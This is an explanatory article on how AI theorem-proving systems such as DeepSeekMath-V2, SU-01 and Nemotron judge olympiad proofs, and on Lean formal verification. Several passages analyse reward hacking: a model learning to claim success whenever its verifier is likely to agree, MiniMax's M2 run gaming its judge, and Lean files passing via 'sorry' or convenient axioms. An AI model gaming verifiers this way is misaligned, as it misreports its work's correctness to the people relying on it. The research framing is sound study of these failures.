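### A verifier trained on experts' marks

DeepSeek, another Chinese AI company, published DeepSeekMath-V2 in November 2025. Shao and colleagues had a model write proofs for contest problems and asked mathematicians to mark a sample of them. The mathematicians gave a complete proof 1, a proof with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof 0. The researchers then trained a verifier to write a critique of a proof and predict its mark without a reference solution.

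The mathematicians also marked the verifier's critiques. The team used these marks to train a *meta-verifier*, which judges whether the errors in a critique are real and justify the score. MiniMax describes no such check on the critiques that trained M3's Verifier Expert.

DeepSeek's model has to mark its own proofs too. After each proof it adds a critique and a score, and its reward is

R = 0.76 × R_proof + 0.24 × R_self

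R_proof is the verifier's score. R_self is the quality of the self-critique, rated from 0 to 1, multiplied by (1 minus the gap between the model's own score and the verifier's). Output in the wrong format gets zero reward.

When the verifier gives a proof 0, the model earns 0.24 if its own critique is sound and reports the flaw, and nothing if it rates the proof complete. A correct proof that the model also rates correct earns 1. Shao and colleagues added the reward for accurate self-assessment because their model tended to rate its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

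Under this rule, the model loses reward for claiming that a flawed proof is correct only if the verifier detects the flaw. If the verifier misses a gap and gives the proof full marks, the model can still earn the whole reward. For any given proof, the model does best to claim success whenever the verifier is likely to agree. It therefore learns to predict the verifier's verdict, which matches an honest assessment of the proof only to the extent that the verifier is right.

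As the proofs improved, marking them by hand took longer, so the team automated it. The verifier writes several critiques of each new proof, and the meta-verifier votes on every critique that reports an error. The proof gets the lowest score only if the vote confirms enough of the critiques that gave that score. If the vote confirms no reported error, the proof counts as correct.

This can remove many false labels. Suppose each critique of a correct proof has a 10% chance of containing an invented error. There is then a 57% chance that at least one of eight critiques contains one, in which case taking the lowest score would mislabel the proof. If the meta-verifier catches 90% of invented errors, and one surviving critique is enough to lower the score, the chance of mislabelling it falls to about 8%. This procedure replaced human marking entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and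 colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

For hard problems, DeepSeek's search resembles MaxProof's but runs far more checks. It starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 checks before any repair, compared with 448 in a full MaxProof search. DeepSeek's system ranks the proofs by average score and revises the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passes all 64 checks.

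A wrong proof that passes a single check 80% of the time would pass all four of four independent checks 41% of the time, but would pass all 64 of 64 less than once in a million tries. However, the verifier must very rarely reject a correct proof. If it did so 10% of the time, a correct proof would pass all 64 checks about once in 850 tries. At 1%, it would pass about half the time. Repeating the check also doesn't help if the verifier can't detect a particular flaw at all.

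Mathematicians marked the final proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. It fully solved four of the six problems from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and partly solved another. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a North American contest for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

### Careful instructions and no training

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, July 2025) shows how well an existing model can do without new training. The pipeline asks the model to write a solution, improve it, and then mark it strictly without repairing anything. The model lists critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, where the conclusion may be true but the solution doesn't establish it. In an optional step that MaxProof lacks, the model reviews this list and deletes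 mistaken objections. It then revises the solution, and the checking starts again. The pipeline accepts a solution only if it passes five checks.

Huang and Yang's pipeline solved five of the six IMO problems whether it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5. MathArena had earlier tested the same three models by having each one make 32 attempts per problem and select its best. They scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% respectively, or between 9 and 16 points out of 42.

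The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 tokens of reasoning per call and almost always used them all on its first attempt. Each later step let it reason further about the same solution, which the 32 separate attempts did not. Huang and Yang also ran the whole procedure "some number of times" to get a correct solution, and they didn't measure the verifier's accuracy.

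MathArena independently tested the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after the code was public. The pipeline scored 94.5% and would have ranked third among 434 human participants. The model alone scored 57.7% and would have ranked 92nd.

Gains this large aren't guaranteed. With the strict checks in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, the newer Gemini 3 Pro scored only 22 points on the 2025 IMO. The instructions, the number of attempts or the marking could explain the difference.

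### Small models that learned from DeepSeek's

Two teams matched M3's IMO score with models less than a tenth of its size, each with about 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. Both teams relied on DeepSeek's models to teach their own what a good proof looks like.

*Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes SU-01, a model from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and several universities. The model first learned from 338,000 examples written by DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, including examples of checking and repairing solutions. It then went through two stages of reinforcement learning. In the first stage, the reward depended only on the final answer. In the second, DeepSeekMath-V2 read each complete proof and marked it right or wrong.

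On the basic half of IMOProofBench, the answer-only stage raised the score from 57.6% to 76.7%, and the proof stage added less than half a point. On the advanced half, the answer-only stage raised the score from 14.8% to 25.2%, and the proof stage raised it to 38.1%. Rewarding final answers therefore improved the proofs, but the advanced half gained more in the proof stage, when a judge read the argument. The proof stage also gave the model practice at repair and replayed its rare successes, so the judge may not account for all of that stage's gain.

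A single AI judge is close to the setup that failed in MiniMax's M2 run. SU-01's developers replaced malformed and repetitive answers before they reached the judge, but the short training may have been the greater protection. SU-01's two stages lasted 200 steps in total, while the hacked M2 proofs that MiniMax sampled came from steps 200 to 250. The steps aren't directly comparable, but a shorter run gives a model less time to learn its judge's weaknesses.

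At test time, SU-01 uses Huang and Yang's procedure, which raised its score from 21 to 35 on the 2025 IMO and from 15 to 35 on the 2026 USAMO. An automatic grader gave the lower scores, and human experts gave the higher ones. SU-01 is much smaller than M3 and started well below it on both contests, but finished within a point of it.

Li and colleagues also report the cutoff for a USAMO gold medal, which is missing from the MaxProof paper. It was 25 points, and the best of the 340 contestants scored 35. M3 would therefore be well above the cutoff even if a marker gave it no points for Problem 2.

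On the USAMO, SU-01 typically used 106,000 tokens for a first solution, 83,000 for a revision and 28,700 for a check. If M3's outputs were similar in length, a full MaxProof search would use about 23 million tokens and cost roughly $27, compared with the maximum of $210.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's small model, which learned from 816,000 examples of writing and checking proofs, also produced by DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The model searches for a proof using DeepSeek's method, starting with 128 proofs and checking each one 64 times. It scored 35 points on the 2025 IMO.

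A co-author who won a gold medal at the 2015 IMO marked all the solutions except the one to Problem 2, a geometry problem. The model had solved it with a long coordinate calculation, and the team thought a person would struggle to check every step, so they used an AI grader with a reference solution instead. M3's proof of the same problem is also a long coordinate calculation, so human marking isn't always an easy fix for unreliable AI judges.

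Yang and colleagues also compared ways of combining an AI judge's scores. They had DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale grade each of DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs of the advanced IMOProofBench problems 64 times. The grades averaged 73.8%, compared with 61.9% from human experts. Giving a proof 0 if any of its 64 grades was 0 lowered the average to 57.7%, which is closer to the experts' score. This supports MiniMax's preference for pessimistic scoring, although the team chose the rule after seeing how well it fitted these human marks.

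### The same score and the same mistakes

| System | Source of judgement in training | Checks per proof in the search | 2025 IMO result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProof with M3 | Lowest of three outside judges | 4 | 35 points |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Its own verifier and meta-verifier | 64 | 5 of 6 problems |
| Huang and Yang's pipeline | No new training | 5 to accept a solution | 5 of 6 problems |
| SU-01 | DeepSeekMath-V2 | Repeated until stable | 35 points |
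| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Examples from DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 64 | 35 points |

The 2025 IMO results can't show which of these methods judges proofs best, because M3, DeepSeekMath-V2, SU-01 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 all solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. On a contest like this, a mediocre verifier can do as well as an excellent one if the search produces enough good proofs.

SU-01 failed Problem 6, where it reordered the columns of the grid and wrongly assumed that this doesn't affect the tiling. M3 made the same mistake with the rows. SU-01's only other failure was Problem 2 of the USAMO, where M3's proof scored two points.

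A similar mistake appeared when Moshkov and colleagues tested NVIDIA's larger Nemotron 3 Ultra on 30 other hard problems. One proof relied on an invalid reordering of columns. Three versions of the model checked it eight times each and gave it full marks all 24 times. More checks by similar models probably wouldn't have helped, but a counterexample refuted the proof's answer.

### How Lean checks a proof

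Lean, which dates from 2013, is a programming language in which mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof as code. Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lean* that a small program called the kernel decides whether a proof is valid. It uses a few fixed rules to check that each step follows from the theorem's assumptions, the axioms or results already proved. The rest of the system doesn't have to be trusted, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

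In Lean, an author can't replace a calculation with "after simplification". Lean has commands that simplify expressions automatically, but they have to produce steps that the kernel accepts. Lean would reject the M2 model's "leads to contradictions" because the model gave no steps, and M3's claim that reordering the rows preserves the number of tiles because it is false.

Confident wording and tidy headings have no effect on Lean's kernel, which rules out the kind of reward hacking that ruined the M2 run. A bug in the kernel could still let a wrong proof through, so users can export a proof and check it independently, as Lean's creator, de Moura, points out in *Lean* (2026). According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean eases a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally check every result.

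### What Lean can't check

The kernel checks the theorem in the code, which may not be the theorem that the mathematician had in mind. Take the unlucky numbers, which can't be written as (*x*² − 1)/(*y*² − 1) with *x* and *y* greater than 1. An obvious definition in Lean would be:

```
def Unlucky (n : ℕ) : Prop :=
  ¬ ∃ x y : ℕ, x > 1 ∧ y > 1 ∧ n = (x^2 - 1) / (y^2 - 1)
```

The second line means that no suitable *x* and *y* exist. The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers, and Lean rounds down when it divides one natural number by another. With *x* = 12 and *y* = 4, the fraction is 143/15, which Lean rounds down to 9. So 9 no longer counts as unlucky, although it should.

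No number is unlucky under this definition. For any *n*, once *y* is large enough, there is an *x* for which the fraction rounds down to *n*. Lean would therefore accept a proof that there are no unlucky numbers, when there are really infinitely many. Writing the equation as *n* × (*y*² − 1) = *x*² − 1 fixes the definition.

A Lean file can also compile without proving what it appears to prove. Its author may have added a convenient axiom, or left a gap marked "sorry", which triggers only a warning. gasstationmanager (2026), in *Updates*, advises people who use AI to write Lean proofs to keep the theorem statements separately. Tools such as Comparator can then confirm that the code proves exactly those statements. Someone still has to read the statements and the definitions they use, but these are usually much shorter than the proof. noze, in the company blog post *Ten mathematical results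 with a Lean certificate*, also identifies this reading as the step people still have to do.

### The falling cost of translation

Until recently, few proofs were worth translating into Lean. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, calls translating them "excruciatingly tedious". A person had to write out steps that any mathematician would skip, and sometimes had to define whole areas of mathematics in Lean first.

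Language models now do much of this. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who runs the formal-proof blog Xena Project, describes the change in a passage quoted by skybrian-links. In June 2026, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced that, under his guidance, one of the company's models had fully formalised a counterexample, then only about a month old, to a conjecture of Paul Erdős. Buzzard found that the code was "sometimes horrible, although sometimes decent", but that it did contain a proof.

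Lean's developers have also published a set of difficult theorems for AI systems to formalise. They hoped that most of the problems would be beyond public frontier models at launch. Axiom Prover, from the start-up Axiom Math, leads Lean's public ranking with 264 problems solved.

### What is left for learned verifiers

Once Lean has checked a proof of the right statement, a learned verifier adds almost no further evidence that the proof is correct. Lean's check can also supply the reward in training. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which wrote its proofs in Lean, helped the company reach a silver-medal score at the 2024 IMO.

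Lean is less useful as a guide before a proof is complete. It rejects an attempt that lacks one small lemma just as it rejects a hopeless one. Its error messages show where the attempt failed, but not whether the approach is worth pursuing. A search like MaxProof's needs that information to choose which attempts to build on.

A failed translation is also ambiguous, because the error may be in the mathematics or only in the code. A learned verifier can help by choosing which attempts to translate. In that role, false negatives matter more than false positives, because a correct proof that the verifier rejects may never be translated, while an incorrect proof that it accepts only wastes some computation before Lean rejects it. MiniMax's strict grading makes sense when AI judges make the final decision, since false positives then matter more, but a more lenient verifier may work better when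 Lean checks the proofs afterward.

Readers also need explanations. Huang and Yang chose ordinary language partly because formal proofs are long and hard to read without special training. Lean's benchmark doesn't measure whether the code is readable. When a paper comes with a Lean file, the kernel has checked only the file. The written proof may still skip a step or contain a mistake that the code avoids, so a person or a learned verifier has to compare the two.

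### The 2026 IMO and MaxProof's successors

AI systems have since passed the scores in the MaxProof paper. The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu, which runs the RedNote app, announced perfect scores at the 2026 IMO in Shanghai for their systems Celia and dots-note-3.0. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, companies received the problems after the contestants had finished and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu says the IMO's organisers graded its solutions and no human intervened during the test.

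InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) also describes an unofficial test by Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures. Das gave the problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI and reported that each scored 42 points.

Official IMO graders gave the proofs from NVIDIA's Nemotron system 30 points, one above the gold-medal line. Like MaxProof, Nemotron writes many proofs, revises the best in response to critiques and selects a final proof in a separate step. Moshkov and colleagues credit DeepSeekMath-V2 as their inspiration and don't discuss MaxProof in their review of related work, but their experiments test several ideas that Nemotron and MaxProof share.

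Their search accepts a proof only if all 16 checks by two separately trained versions of the model are favourable. On the 300 proofs the team used to test its verifiers, this rule accepted 1.1% of the wrong ones, about a quarter as many as eight checks by the stricter version alone accepted. Allowing two unfavourable checks out of 16 raised the figure to 17%. The unanimous rule also rejected 81% of the correct proofs, but these stay in the pool, where the system can revise them or submit one at the end, whereas a wrongly accepted proof can end the search. This is good evidence for MiniMax's decision to prioritise avoiding false positives, at least during a search.

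Using different models also helped to find proofs. On the 30 test problems, increasing one version's first attempts from 128 to 256 raised the total score from 135 to 139 out of 210. Adding 64 attempts by another version raised it to 159 for about the same number of tokens. MaxProof uses one merged model for everything, so it may miss proofs that a second model would find.

Giving the model information from other proofs, or having it draw on several proofs at once, sometimes sped up the early rounds but didn't improve the final results. MaxProof's summaries of other attempts serve a similar purpose, so they may not help much either.

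The system's own verifier estimated its total at about 32 points, about two more than the official graders awarded. Three models from other companies (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) graded the proofs after the contest and reached about the same total as the verifier. The verifier and the three models all gave too much credit for Problems 3 and 6, where the official graders awarded one point each. If M3's 2025 IMO score were overestimated by the same amount, its true score would be below the gold-medal line.

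MiniMax does not appear to have released an M4. The newest entry in Releasebot's *MiniMax Release Notes* (2026), last updated on 11 November, is an image generator, and the latest language model listed is M3.1 Flash.

### From olympiads to open problems

AI systems now also solve problems that no person had solved. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI released ten results on questions that had been stuck for at least a decade, each with a Lean proof. According to the noze post, the stated computing cost was about $2,000 for all ten. OpenAI takes responsibility for the proofs' correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. On 8 September, OpenAI settled a long-standing question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and Cook notes that it posted a Lean proof at the same time.

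MiniMax's way of training M3 doesn't transfer directly to open problems, because two of its three judges need a rubric derived from a reference solution, and open problems have none. DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier works without a reference solution, and MaxProof's search can too. Moshkov and colleagues describe a similar system already used for research, Google's Aletheia, which has separate parts for writing, verifying and revising proofs.

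Lean doesn't yet cover all of this work. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* reported in November that about 45% of them came with code that a computer can check. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three manuscripts the day after posting because of a sign error. Human readers and learned verifiers still have to find such errors in the roughly 400 manuscripts without code.
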